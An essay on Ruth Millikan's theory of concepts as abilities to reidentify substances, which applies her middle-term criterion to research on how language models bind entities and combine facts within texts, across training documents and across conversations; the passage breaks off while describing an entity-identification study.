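# Ruth Millikan's "On Clear and Confused Ideas" and whether language models recognize the same thing again

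## Millikan's theory of concepts as abilities to recognize the same thing again

Ruth Garrett Millikan is an American philosopher of mind, language and biology at the University of Connecticut. Her book *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) gives a theory of what it takes to have a concept of a person, a kind of thing or a stuff such as milk. Roughly, someone with the concept must be able to recognize the thing when they meet it again and keep together what they learn about it. Much of the theory had already appeared in her article *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998). On Millikan's view, a small child learns to recognize the three things in the article's subtitle, "More Mama, more milk, and more mouse", in basically the same way.

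The theory covers only one sort of concept. People also speak of the concept *or* and the concept *hurrah*, and Millikan, borrowing Wittgenstein's comparison of words to the tools in a toolbox, thinks it is hopeless to look for a single account of them all. She holds that any animal that gathers practical knowledge of particular things over time must have concepts of those things, whether or not it can talk, so the theory is not mainly about words. It describes what concepts do. Millikan compares it to the first level of David Marr's theory of vision, which describes the task vision performs and leaves how the brain performs it for later.

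### What counts as a substance

Millikan adapts the word "substance" from Aristotle and uses it for anything about which you can learn something in one encounter that you can use in the next. If you learn that a man called Xavier knows Greek, has blue eyes and likes lobster, you can expect all of this to be true the next time you meet him. If you see a cat eat fish, you have also learned something about the cat next door. If you find that ice is slippery this winter, you can expect it to be slippery next winter. Xavier, cats and ice are therefore all substances, although philosophers have usually treated individuals, kinds and stuffs as very different.

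Not everything you learn about a thing carries over to the next encounter. Xavier may be asleep today and talking tomorrow, and after a black cat the next one may be striped. Even what carries over is mostly only probable, since some cats dislike fish and a stroke could take away Xavier's Greek. But examining a red square teaches you nothing about the next one beyond what you could have learned about red things and square things separately. Red sulphur, though it looks like the same sort of combination, is a distinct form of sulphur with its own set of properties, so a chemist who tests one sample learns about the rest. Millikan uses this example in *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*, her reply to the commentators on the 1998 article.

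The contrast is one of degree. In the same reply, Millikan accepts a correction from the commentators Angelo Cangelosi and Domenico Parisi, who pointed out that one can learn things even about white, such as that it gets dirty easily. She adds that squares have equal sides and diagonals and fit together in predictable ways. Some things are better substances than others because more of what one learns about them carries over, or because it carries over more reliably.

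A substance, unlike a lucky run of resemblances, stays the same for a reason, and the reasons vary. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Millikan, give three examples. Samples of water are alike because water has a stable chemical structure, cats are alike mostly because of common ancestry, and a child's teddy bear stays the same from day to day because of physical conservation laws. Chairs, which Millikan discusses in the 1998 article, resemble one another partly because human limbs and torsos do and partly because makers copy designs. Copying explains much of the sameness in other cases too. Papineau and Shea (2002), in their review *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, mention the printed texts of Magna Carta, which agree because they all descend from one original. On Millikan's account, a child can have a concept of cats with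 no idea of what holds cats together as a kind, provided the child knows how to make use of the fact that something does.

Because Millikan takes concepts to be abilities to recognize the same thing again, she can treat the concepts of Mama and mouse alike. She thinks a child first meets mouse again much as it meets Mama again, and need not first single out this mouse as distinct from its brother. This is simpler than classifying, which is what calling something a mouse amounts to on the more usual view. To classify, one must have a particular animal in mind and say that it belongs to a category. Identifying can also start from less information. A librarian who classifies a book has examined its contents, whereas a child who identifies a mouse may have only glimpsed it and has to supply the rest from memory.

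There is also a regress argument against the view that we learn the color of Xavier's eyes by ordinary induction from observed meetings with Xavier to unobserved ones. This induction would require a concept of a meeting with Xavier, and therefore a concept of Xavier. But according to Millikan, having a concept of Xavier partly consists in knowing how to generalize from one meeting with him to another, which is what the induction was supposed to explain.

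### Why it is hard to tell that one has met a thing again

Memory is useful because we can't observe most of a thing's properties most of the time. If every cat we came across were eating a fish, we wouldn't need to remember that cats eat fish. Usually we miss a property simply because we aren't in the right position to observe it. We have to put sugar in our mouths to tell that it is sweet. Xavier knows Greek, but we seldom hear him speak it. We can't see the design on the front of a quilt from behind, and we find out that a cat scratches by disturbing it.

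Millikan therefore regards recognizing the same thing again as the most central problem in cognition. Xavier shows you something different each time you meet him. This makes stored knowledge about him worth having, but also hard to use, because you must first be able to tell that the man in front of you is Xavier. Building up that knowledge is equally hard, since you can't add today's discovery to yesterday's without grasping that both concern the same man.

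To reidentify a substance is to treat new information as being about the same substance as earlier information, and to use the two together. Millikan's example is yogurt. Suppose you are hungry and know two things: yogurt makes a good snack, and your refrigerator has some in it. If you had stored the first fact under a mental diamond and the second under a mental heart, with nothing to connect them, you would have all the information you needed and would still go hungry. Millikan warns that the diamond and the heart are a caricature, because they leave open what the mind has to do, beyond producing the same symbol twice, to treat two pieces of information as being about one thing.

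Nobody reidentifies things perfectly, and a person who took no risk of mistaking someone else for Xavier would almost never recognize Xavier. So people pick up as many fairly reliable signs as they can. You can recognize your sister from many angles, and by her voice, posture, footsteps on the stairs, handwriting or coat. Any of these signs can mislead you, and Millikan denies that any one of them is the definitive test of who she is, because each method works only when conditions outside the thinker are right for it. Checking those conditions means identifying something else, with the same risk of error.

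### Concepts, conceptions and templates

A substance concept is the ability to reidentify a substance, together with some grasp of what one can learn about it. Two people can have the same ability but exercise it in different ways. One person may tie a shoe by winding one lace around a loop in the other, and another by knotting two loops together, but both can tie their shoes. Similarly, a child and an organic chemist can both identify sugar, although the chemist has much better tests for it and knows to ask questions about it that would not occur to the child.

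In Millikan's terms, the child and the chemist share a concept of sugar but have different conceptions of it. A conception consists of a person's ways of recognizing a substance and the expectations that person carries from one encounter with it to the next. Two competent English speakers can have conceptions of the same substance with nothing in common, and neither need be the correct one, because no single conception goes with a word. Millikan admits that the terminology is awkward. Psychologists studying "concepts" have mostly studied what she calls conceptions, and in the reply to her commentators she says that this is exactly what they should be studying. She disagrees with them only about what conceptions do. In her view, we use conceptions to identify a substance, but they do not determine which substance the concept is of.

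The expectations come from what Millikan calls a substance template, a general category such as person, animal species or chemical element that tells a learner which questions have stable answers for its members. Mama has a height, but gold doesn't. Gold has a melting point, but chairs in general don't, though a particular chair may. All chemical elements have some atomic number and some electrical conductivity, and the learner has only to find out the values. Someone with no sense of such differences could hardly collect useful information about anything, however good they were at recognizing it. As Papineau and Shea note, the name is often enough to bring in the template. Anyone who takes "aluminium" for the name of a metal already knows to expect a fixed density from sample to sample and no fixed shape.

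Templates explain how someone can learn so much from a single encounter. Millikan says that even a very young child can see at a glance that a new piece of furniture will stay good for climbing and that a new uncle may tire of being climbed on. Without templates, the child would have to test each property repeatedly to find out whether it lasts.

### Why an ability is not a disposition

If no way of recognizing a thing defines it, something else must determine what a concept is a concept of. Millikan spends much of the book arguing against the obvious answer, that the owner's own practice determines it, so that my concept of cats covers whatever I would call a cat. Her argument depends on a distinction between abilities and dispositions.

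A disposition is what something would do under certain conditions, as glass would break if struck. In *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of*, a paper from the early 1990s, Millikan points out that people do many things without knowing how to do them, such as denting the carpet by standing on it, tripping and falling, or winning the state lottery. They must have had a disposition to do each of these things in the circumstances, but doing them wasn't a skill. Know-how is tied to purposes. It also survives failure, because someone who knows how to walk still trips now and then, and this doesn't make tripping part of the skill.

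"On Clear and Confused Ideas" says that a person can do a thing if they would succeed in it, on trying, "under the conditions that accounted for their … past successes", as quoted by Ryder and colleagues. Abilities do imply dispositions, but the conditions that matter are those that explain how the ability came to exist, and these may be absent now. Papineau and Shea conclude that a thinker could still have the ability to recognize something that they could not recognize in any circumstances now possible. This is far from the everyday sense of the word, and they call Millikan's "ability" a term of art. Louise Antony has argued for a dispositional account instead. Millikan replies that, on such an account, people who have only succeeded by accident would count as having abilities.

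Millikan's best-known example is about her mother, who at age three saw her own father come in one evening without his beard and insisted on calling him "Uncle Albert". Millikan takes it as obvious that the girl was wrong, by her own standards as well as the adults', because she was trying to pick out Uncle Albert and picked out her father instead. If the name referred to whoever she was disposed to apply it to, she would have been right.

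Millikan then uses the example to question a remark by the linguist George Lakoff that two-year-olds have different categories from adults because they commonly call lions and tigers "kitty". She asks how Lakoff knows that the children don't take lions for big kitties. A child who wobbles and falls off a bicycle has partly learned to ride it, rather than fully learned some other activity. Likewise, the two-year-old may have partly learned to recognize cats. On this reading, when the child later stops calling lions "kitty", its way of recognizing cats has changed but the meaning of the word has not.

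Millikan argues against descriptionism, her name for the view that a concept covers whatever fits the description its owner associates with it. In the classical version, my concept of Aristotle is a concept of whoever taught Alexander. Psychologists have replaced the single description with family resemblances, remembered examples or small theories, but Millikan thinks most of them still assume that something in the owner's head determines what the concept covers. She later regretted the label. She objects to any view on which my methods of applying a concept determine what falls under it, even if those methods involve no descriptions and I recognize the thing by smell. She says one could define a frog's "prey" as whatever the frog happens to snap up with its tongue, but a biologist would then need a new word for what the snapping is designed to catch.

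The Uncle Albert case is strong evidence for Millikan's view, because the girl knew a definite man by that name, and a theory that makes her statement true fails to explain what a mistake is. The "kitty" case is weaker evidence, because house cats and the cat family are both real kinds and a toddler might be tracking either. Millikan's question to Lakoff shows that the children's usage does not prove his reading, but it does not prove hers either. She still needs to explain what makes a learner's early attempts aim at one substance rather than a closely related one, and her explanation appeals to the history and biological purpose of the mechanisms that do the recognizing.

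### Three ways for a concept to fail

Because what a concept is of depends partly on the world, a concept can be defective without its owner noticing. An equivocal concept merges information about two or more substances. Redundant concepts are two or more concepts of one substance that a thinker treats as concepts of different things. An empty concept is a would-be concept that tracks no real substance. In her 1997 Romanell Lecture, *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, Millikan argues that nobody can rule out any of these defects by reflection alone, and that finding them takes experience of the world.

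Millikan later revised her account of the child and the lions in these terms. The child combines what it sees of tigers at the zoo with what people tell it about house cats, all under "kitty". So in the reply to her commentators, Millikan says that the child's concept hovers between the cat family and the house cat, and that it is both equivocal and improving. She thinks many concepts start out like this, and that much of the history of science consists of separating what they confuse, as physicists did with weight and mass.

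### From substance concepts to unicepts

In *Beyond Concepts* (2017), Millikan gave up the word "concept" altogether. According to Bar-On's *Summary Notes* on the book, which Millikan lightly edited, the older notion had covered two things that Millikan now names separately. A unitracker is the mechanism that recognizes incoming information as being about the same thing again. It feeds a unicept, which is one individual's store of information about one thing.

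Millikan stated the position briefly on The Brains Blog on September 15, 2025. She writes in *Unicepts* that a unicept refers to "whatever it has been collecting information about", though it may have collected misinformation as well. Unicepts can have the same defects as concepts. A unicept that has run several things together is equivocal, and if a person has information about one thing in several unicepts, as people once did with the morning star and the evening star, those unicepts are redundant. The main change is that each unicept belongs to one person, whereas many people can share a concept. In support of this change, Millikan says that a normal child learns some 40,000 words in its first 14 years. She finds it incredible that adults silently hand over 40,000 definitions when neither they nor the children could say how. This is a good argument against shared definitions, but a weaker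 one against the idea that each child builds up its own prototypes from examples.

Some doubt that Millikan needed the new word "unicept", or that its meaning is settled. According to the review of *Beyond Concepts* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she describes a unicept in one place as a link between pieces of stored information, in another as a faculty, and most often as a component of beliefs and other attitudes. Shea, in his *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'*, suggests that she has revised the standard picture of concepts more than replaced it. He adds that, by her own theory, she and her rivals are probably collecting information about the same thing, and so referring to it, whatever they call it. Millikan says that too little is known about the brain to guess what a unicept physically is. She compares it to a node in a vast network of associations, which brings up different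 information on different occasions.

### What a language model is

Millikan's account of what a concept does makes no mention of neurons, and as early as the 1998 exchange Cangelosi and Parisi were, in her words, ready to "supply even computers with substance concepts". Large language models now raise most sharply the question of whether computers can have such concepts. A language model is a network of numerical weights that its developers train to predict text, usually the next word or piece of a word from everything before it. During training it processes a huge body of text, in which a famous person's name may occur many thousands of times, and it stores what it retains in the weights. In use it also has a context, the text it is currently processing, which may concern somebody's neighbor whom no training document mentioned. The model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers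 and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which alters it according to the surrounding text. A single mention of "Xavier" therefore has a series of internal states, one after each layer, and two mentions of the name that start out much the same can be quite different by the last layer.

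## A patient who greets his doctor by name every day

A language model may respond to the name "Xavier" in exactly the same way on two occasions. Does that mean it recognizes Xavier? Millikan's answer depends on the case of a patient called Zak, which Papineau and Shea retell in their review. Zak is a philosophy professor with selective amnesia after a stroke. The same doctor visits him every morning, and Zak reads his name tag and says "Hello, Dr. Helm". Zak can say that Dr. Helm is his doctor, but he never remembers having met him before and recalls nothing of their daily routine.

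Even if Zak has exactly the same thought about Dr. Helm each morning, Millikan denies that Zak can reidentify him. Zak gets the name right because he reads it from the tag, and nothing he learned on Monday helps him on Tuesday.

### Repeating a thought and recognizing a thing

In the chapter *Content and Vehicle in Perception*, Millikan (2000) calls the view she opposes "the repetition view of reidentifying". On this view, you recognize a thing if you respond to it the same way as before, whether with an action, a word or a concept. Millikan thinks philosophers and psychologists have mostly taken this to be obvious.

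Against it, Millikan separates the vehicle of a representation from what it represents. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as a word on a page or a pattern of brain activity. In *Images of Identity*, a 1997 article she reworked for the book, she imagines that you see one apple twice, from the same angle and in the same light, and have exactly the same perceptual and mental response each time. This alone doesn't amount to recognizing the apple as the one you saw before. Conversely, if you keep your eyes on a moving object, you take it to be one object throughout, even if all its visible properties change.

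A mind needs some way of marking that two of its representations concern the same thing, and using the same vehicle twice is only one possibility. The philosopher P. F. Strawson pictured a person's knowledge as a map with one dot for each individual and a line from that dot for each thing the person knows about that individual. A brain might instead mark sameness by firing groups of neurons in synchrony. In cats and monkeys, neuroscientists have found synchronous firing among cells that respond to different properties of one seen object. Millikan points out that this could be a by-product. Black clouds carry information about rain, but that doesn't make them representations of rain. Evidence that synchrony is the brain's marker would have to show that the brain uses it as one.

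### The middle term

Millikan means use in inference. From "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal" we can infer "Socrates is mortal", because "man" occurs in both premises. Logicians call this shared term the middle term. According to Millikan, to recognize that two representations are of the same thing is simply to be "disposed to pair these as a middle term".

In the yogurt example, the hungry person starts from two facts:

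1. Yogurt is good to eat.
2. There is yogurt in the refrigerator.

She concludes from these premises that there is something good to eat in the refrigerator, and she opens it. Yogurt is the middle term, which connects the premises but does not appear in the conclusion.

If she has stored one fact under the mental diamond and the other under the mental heart, she has only "diamond is good to eat" and "heart is in the refrigerator", and can't conclude that the refrigerator contains something good to eat. She could solve the problem by storing both facts under the diamond, or by keeping the two symbols and linking them, as long as her inference process uses the link. But using the diamond for both helps only if her mind matches one diamond with the other. Otherwise she still can't combine the two facts, even though they share a symbol.

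Zak is in this last position. If Dr. Helm mentioned on Monday that he can't eat nuts, Zak would still offer him a praline on Tuesday. Zak thinks "Dr. Helm" on both days, but he can't connect what he learned on Monday with the man visiting him on Tuesday.

Millikan uses "inference" broadly to include perception, action and learning. If you want to congratulate a man on his engagement, seeing him in the lounge helps only if you recognize him as the man who got engaged. A baby who has met one scolding adult and three kind ones learns different things depending on which of them it takes to be the same person. Any of these identifications can be wrong, as when someone mistakes Jim for Bill. Millikan therefore adds that what counts as a marker of sameness depends on how evolution designed the system to work. This fits her view that an ability is more than a disposition.

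### What happens when someone accepts an identity

Suppose the hungry person now discovers that diamond and heart are the same stuff. Millikan denies that this discovery gives her a new belief that the two are identical. On Strawson's map, someone who learns that two dots stand for one person erases one dot and moves its lines to the other, without adding a new line. Millikan holds that the job of an identity sentence is to make the hearer merge two concepts. "It is not the job of an identity sentence to induce a belief," she writes, in a passage that Papineau and Shea quote.

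Millikan argues that keeping both symbols and adding a mental equation between them amounts to merging them into one. In formal logic, one can often replace an axiom with a rule of inference without changing what one can prove. Similarly, a mind that follows the equation treats the two symbols as interchangeable, so for that mind they are a single symbol. A mind that stores the equation but ignores it hasn't accepted that the two symbols stand for the same thing.

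Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, argues that people who take two things for one, or one thing for two, have false implicit beliefs about identity. On Millikan's account, the fault lies in their concepts, and they need not have any such belief.

Papineau and Shea raise a difficulty about doubt. The film star Cary Grant was born Archie Leach, grew up poor in Bristol and performed in a circus. Suppose you have believed this for most of your life, and then a glimpse of a magazine makes you wonder whether Archie Leach was really Clark Gable. You can plainly wonder this, but if you merged your concepts of Grant and Leach long ago, you no longer have a separate concept of Leach to wonder with. Millikan answers that separating a merged concept takes theoretical reconstruction. You have to guess which pieces of information belong to whom, because you haven't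 stored where each came from. Papineau and Shea accept this for some cases. In others the doubt seems to take no reconstruction, as when you ask yourself whether Jim really was the man you saw robbing the grocery store.

Papineau and Shea suggest several replies Millikan could give. The mind may think about some things in two separate media, such as visual images and theory, and be able to pass information between them without ever merging the concepts. Or the doubt may be about one's own concepts. You know that other people have separate concepts of Cary Grant and Archie Leach, and you ask whether you would do better to have separate concepts too. This makes every such doubt a thought about thoughts, which Papineau and Shea admit may seem unattractive. The robbery case may be different, because "the man who robbed the store" is a description, and Millikan can allow ordinary beliefs about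 who fits a description.

Finally, people may seldom accept an identity completely. The brain might treat two vehicles as one for some purposes and keep them apart for others. This seems to me the most widely applicable reply, but it makes Millikan's claim less interesting, as Papineau and Shea concede, because minds would then rarely get the full benefit of merging. The reply also describes language models rather well, since they often combine two pieces of information in one setting and fail to combine them in another.

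### Within one text

We can apply the middle-term criterion to a language model without deciding whether its words refer to anything. The test is whether the model combines information about a thing from one point with information about the same thing from another. In the easiest case, both pieces of information are in a single context. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie, a model has to match the pie in the question with the pie in the statement.

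Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, investigated how models do this. They ran a model on two similar texts, copied its internal state at the last word from one run into the other, and looked at how the answer changed. In one of their examples, the original text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. After the transplant, the model's answer to the original question shows what the copied state contained:

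- "Jam" means that the state pointed to the second pair in the list (a positional mechanism).
- "Ale" means that it pointed to whatever goes with Ann (a lexical mechanism).
- "Pie" means that it pointed directly to the word "pie" (a reflexive mechanism).

These models read from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" the state for "Tim" can't contain anything about the tea that comes later. When asked who loves tea, the model needs another way back to Tim, which the direct pointer provides. To check that the copied state was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a pointer to "cod" into a text that didn't mention cod, and the model did not answer "cod".

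All three mechanisms appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 2 and 72 billion weights. The researchers tested all nine models on two kinds of task and two of the models on ten kinds. They also gave a small Gemma model longer lists of 20 groups, with three items in each. Position determined the model's answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of its behavior in the middle, where the other two mechanisms also contributed. A formula that combined all three mechanisms predicted this model's answers with a similarity score of 0.95 out of 1. A formula based on exact position alone scored 0.44, worse than assuming that every answer is equally likely.

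This is the kind of evidence Millikan wanted about synchrony. The researchers found something inside the model that correlates with sameness and showed that changing it changes which facts the model puts together. The positional mechanism is also a good example of a marker that does not work by repeating a vehicle, since being second in a list is not a way of resembling anything.

Models can carry out several such steps in a row. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tables of facts and asked questions that required looking up one entry to find the next. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. When he repeated the tables and the question, it got every chain of two or three lookups right, and more than 75% of chains of four. This is only matching words in tables, but within a text the model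 clearly does not have Zak's problem. As far as the story goes, Zak does not have it during a single visit either.

### From training to a new text

A user writes that she has a free afternoon in Paris and likes Impressionist painting, and a chatbot suggests the Musée d'Orsay. The chatbot has combined a premise from her message with one its weights hold from training, and Paris is the middle term that connects them. Chatbots make such inferences all the time and would be of little use if they couldn't.

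Recalling a fact would be weaker evidence than the suggestion about the museum, which depends on both premises. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When asked for one fact about a person, such as a birthday or an employer, the models could answer correctly 97% of the time. But giving a fixed reply to a name may show no more than Zak's "my doctor" does.

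When a model reads a famous name, it resembles Zak meeting a friend from before his stroke, assuming his older memories survived. If the name belongs to the user's neighbor, the model's weights contain nothing about that person, and it can use only the current text.

### Across separate training documents

Combining two facts learned from different documents is much harder for a model. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The question doesn't mention Hay, the middle term that links the two facts. The researchers used 693 such chains. For 450, the training included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw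 only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

All four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, learned the separate facts. They did well on the new combined questions if they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Forcing a model to store the two facts in layers in the right order didn't help, and neither did training it to represent Hay internally as an intermediate step.

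This is very close to the diamond and the heart. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model learns Hay in one form as the answer to a question about Russ, but needs another form to look up where she was born. Writing the name down would solve this, because "Hay" would then be a word in the context, which the model can use like any other.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found direct evidence of the mismatch in small models trained on artificial facts. They took a model's internal state when it had reached the connecting item as an answer, and put that state where the item would normally appear in a question. The model could not get from there to the second fact. When they added training examples that map each connecting item to itself, the equivalent of "Hay is Hay", the models could combine facts they had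 never seen combined, even though these examples contain no information about anyone. The models were almost always right in the simplest setting, but accuracy fell as the number of possible combinations grew.

This very closely parallels Millikan's claim that accepting an identity reorganizes what one has without adding to it. But according to Lin and colleagues, the extra examples lead the model to associate Russ directly with Showing, so it doesn't reason through Hay when it answers the question. Millikan counts learning among the uses of a middle term, so one could say that the pairing took place during training. Still, a model that had only the finished association could not use Hay for anything else.

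In another set of small models, the failure comes after the connecting item has taken the right form. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that as training went on, a model came to represent an item in the same way whichever fact led to it. They could replace the representation from one fact with that from another, and the model would still reach the right answer. But this worked only if the fact needed for the second step had already been used as a second step in training. Otherwise the lower layers still built the correct representation, but the upper layers had learned only to turn it into an output word and could not use it for the second step. This is the closest result here to Zak's case, because the model repeats the right vehicle and can't use it. The researchers largely fixed the problem by running the model's output through the same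 layers a second time.

Karmim and colleagues found that a model's ability to combine facts can also be limited to particular people. They invented people who each had a friend and an enemy, and tested GPT-2 models on questions such as when someone's friend was born. For people whom the training text had described in such combinations, the models reached up to 76% accuracy on questions they had not seen. For people who had appeared only in separate biographies, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% in all nine versions of the training. They conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. On Millikan's theory, an ability can cover some people and not others, since each substance concept is a separate ability. But a human learner can also acquire new substance concepts easily, and these models could not do so from separate biographies.

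Results from small models and freshly taught facts don't necessarily hold more generally. Balesni and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B could combine an invented fact with one from its original training. After learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes say who created her favorite language. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly over 17 sets of such facts, without writing out any intermediate steps. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary training text gives a model plenty of practice in copying and restating, which partly serves the same purpose as "Hay is Hay".

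Larger models have improved quickly. Greenblatt asked them questions that combine facts they already knew, such as the motto of the 35th state to join the United States, and tried to choose combinations they were unlikely to have memorized. When the models had to answer at once, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-step questions right. For Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. These were irrelevant to the answer, but without them Gemini 3 Pro got only 46% of the two-step questions right. These results are from January 2026, and newer models have since come out.

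These experiments all test whether a model can join two facts. Millikan also cares about gathering many small pieces of information in one place, and the most striking result on this comes from Treutlein and colleagues' *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They trained GPT-3.5 models on distances and directions between known cities and hidden ones with labels such as "City 50337", using about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. They never told the models which cities these were, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away from them. When asked afterwards to name the hidden cities, the models were right 56% of the time on average. They also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries.

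Here a model built up a store of information under a new label and then connected it with what it already had on Paris. This looks a lot like merging two dots. In a complete merger, new facts about City 50337 would also carry over to Paris, and asking about City 50337 can't show whether they do. The ability was also unreliable, and the model learned from unusually tidy examples that used the same label every time. Still, Zak could not have done this, because he could hear 5,000 facts about Dr. Helm on 5,000 mornings and never put them together.

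### Across conversations

A conversation normally doesn't change a model's weights. If the system keeps no other record, the model won't remember a user who returns the next day. She can introduce herself in the same words, and the model may go through exactly the same internal states in response. As in Millikan's apple example, there is perfect repetition without recognition. The model is in Zak's position here, and it may greet the user by name every morning because she gives her name each time.

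Many chatbots now have a memory, which usually means that a program saves notes on earlier conversations and adds some of them to the context of a new one. The model reads them like any other text. This is like a nurse handing Zak a page headed "Dr. Helm" before each visit, with a line about the nuts. Zak would then not offer Dr. Helm pralines, but he still wouldn't remember him.

Has anyone reidentified Dr. Helm in this case? According to Papineau and Shea, Millikan's criterion allows one of a thinker's subsystems to do the pairing. So it seems reasonable to say that the model, notes and program can together reidentify a user, even though the model alone can't. How well they do it depends partly on how the program matches notes to users. If it matches them by account, the model will greet a man using his wife's account as if he were her.

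## Twins taken for one person, and other confused or empty concepts

A chatbot that greets a man as his wife because he is using her account has begun to merge two people. In her Romanell Lecture, Millikan uses an example about twins to show how a good concept can become equivocal. Suppose you have known a Dr. Peters for some time and then meet his identical twin, also a Dr. Peters, without realizing there are two of them. Until you met the twin, your thoughts were about the first Dr. Peters. From then on, you store what you learn about either man in the same place. Millikan says something similar happens to her every semester, when she mixes up her new students.

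Millikan treats a well-known philosophical puzzle in the same way. A traveler wakes up on a planet where the rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes just like water. Many philosophers think his thoughts of "water" will switch to the new liquid after a while, and that he will then be wrong about his own past when he recalls believing last year that this stuff was wet. They assume that two different things require two different thoughts, but Millikan denies this. On her view, the traveler soon has a single thought that covers both liquids, and his mistake is to suppose he always had it.

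Whole communities can share an equivocal concept. Millikan's example is weight, before physicists distinguished it from mass. Weight is the pull of gravity on an object, so it changes if you take the object to the Moon, while the object's mass stays the same. In any one place the two are proportional, so people who never traveled far could treat them as one quantity for centuries without it causing problems.

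### Why there may be no answer to which twin you mean

If you now think that Dr. Peters plays the cello, which twin is your thought about? Millikan says in her reply to commentators that it is "useless" to press this question in sufficiently abnormal cases.

Her reason comes from biology. When a substance concept develops normally, the information in it comes from one substance, and that is what the concept is of. A concept that contains information from two men has not developed normally. Biologists still call a diseased or malformed heart a heart because of how it relates to healthy ones. But they aren't interested in exactly how malformed it would have to be to stop being a heart, because there is no natural line there. Millikan thinks the same is true of concepts.

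This seems right if you have met the twins equally often. If you have known one of them for twenty years and spoken to his brother once, it is more natural to say that your concept is still of the first man and contains one mistake. Between these cases, there is no particular meeting at which the concept stops being of one twin. A drawback of Millikan's answer is that if only one of the twins plays the cello, your belief that Dr. Peters plays it is neither clearly true nor clearly false. But we can still say which twin you heard playing, and which of your expectations will turn out wrong.

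The psychologist Josef Perner suggested that someone who has taken twins for one person would need to focus on a set of features that defines each twin to sort out the confusion. Millikan sees no reason to think so. This fits her view that we recognize people by many fallible signs, none of which defines them.

### How people find out that a concept is confused

In chapter 7 of the book, Millikan sets out to answer the complaint that if what you are thinking about depends on the world outside you, you can't know what it is. She calls this complaint "entirely reasonable." She holds that knowing what you are thinking of is being able to recognize it when you think of it again. You can't compare your thought directly with Dr. Peters, but you can compare it with another thought.

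The test is whether judgments that you reach in different ways agree. A box that looks cubical also feels cubical, and it still looks cubical as you walk around it. A mercury thermometer, a gas thermometer and a metal strip all give the same temperature for the same bath. In Millikan's view, this agreement is strong evidence that temperature is a real property, and you can have this evidence without knowing how a thermometer works. Logic doesn't guarantee the agreement. If you look at a rock after staring at a waterfall for a minute or two, it seems to be moving and standing still at once.

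To notice a disagreement, you must know which properties exclude each other. You can't tell by touch that an apple is red, but this doesn't show that it isn't red. Which differences count as conflicts also depends on the substance template. For example, two pieces of gold can differ in shape but not in density.

You can detect an equivocal concept by the contradictions it produces, which depend on where the information came from. In *Millikan's Consistency Testers and the Cultural Evolution of Concepts*, Shea gives the example of John Baker, whom you take to be both a musician and an actor. The songs are introspective and highly political, but in public appearances the actor is bombastic and has no interest in politics. Eventually you realize that there are two John Bakers. When two concepts are redundant, the same properties keep turning up under both and never conflict. Lois Lane could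 work out in this way that Clark Kent is Superman. The sign of an empty concept is that there are few different ways to apply it.

These signs are not always available. If the two Dr. Peterses were alike in everything you cared to notice, you might never find out that they were two people. A contradiction also doesn't show which of your concepts is at fault. In another of Shea's examples, someone measures a liquid's boiling point with a faulty thermometer and mistakes methanol for ethanol, even though there is nothing wrong with their concept of ethanol.

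Millikan proposed in 1984 that the human mind does this checking automatically, and that a contradiction makes us less inclined to keep using the concepts involved in the same way. Shea finds good evidence for the first half. When psychologists ask people the same question several times, they are more confident in the answers they give consistently, and their confidence follows consistency more closely than accuracy. But Shea knows of no experiment that directly tests whether a contradiction changes how people use a concept afterwards. In his 2025 commentary on Millikan's post about unicepts, he again calls the idea that minds check for coherence plausible but "little-investigated empirically".

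Shea also reports that people can be surprisingly tolerant of contradictions between judgments they make in different contexts. He takes this to fit Millikan's proposal, since she thinks we compare only the judgments we are making at the time. This tolerance makes it harder to discover that you have taken two people for one, because the contradictions that would reveal the mistake are usually between judgments made in different contexts. For example, you might hear John Baker's songs at home and see him on television a month later.

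### Two Georgias and one basketball team

Researchers can look for confusion in a language model by comparing its internal states at different mentions of a name. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, did this for nearly 8,000 people, places and other things, using about 160,000 sentences. They tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, all small by current standards.

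They gave the model each sentence twice in a row, so that when it reached the name for the second time it had already read the whole sentence. They recorded its state at that point and reduced it to 20 numbers. For each person or thing, they then averaged the states of all its mentions, and assigned every mention in the data to whichever average was nearest. The mentions nearest to one average form a cluster, which gets two scores:

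- Purity is the share of the cluster that belongs to whoever or whatever is most common in it.
- Inverse purity is the share of a thing's mentions that ended up in its own cluster.

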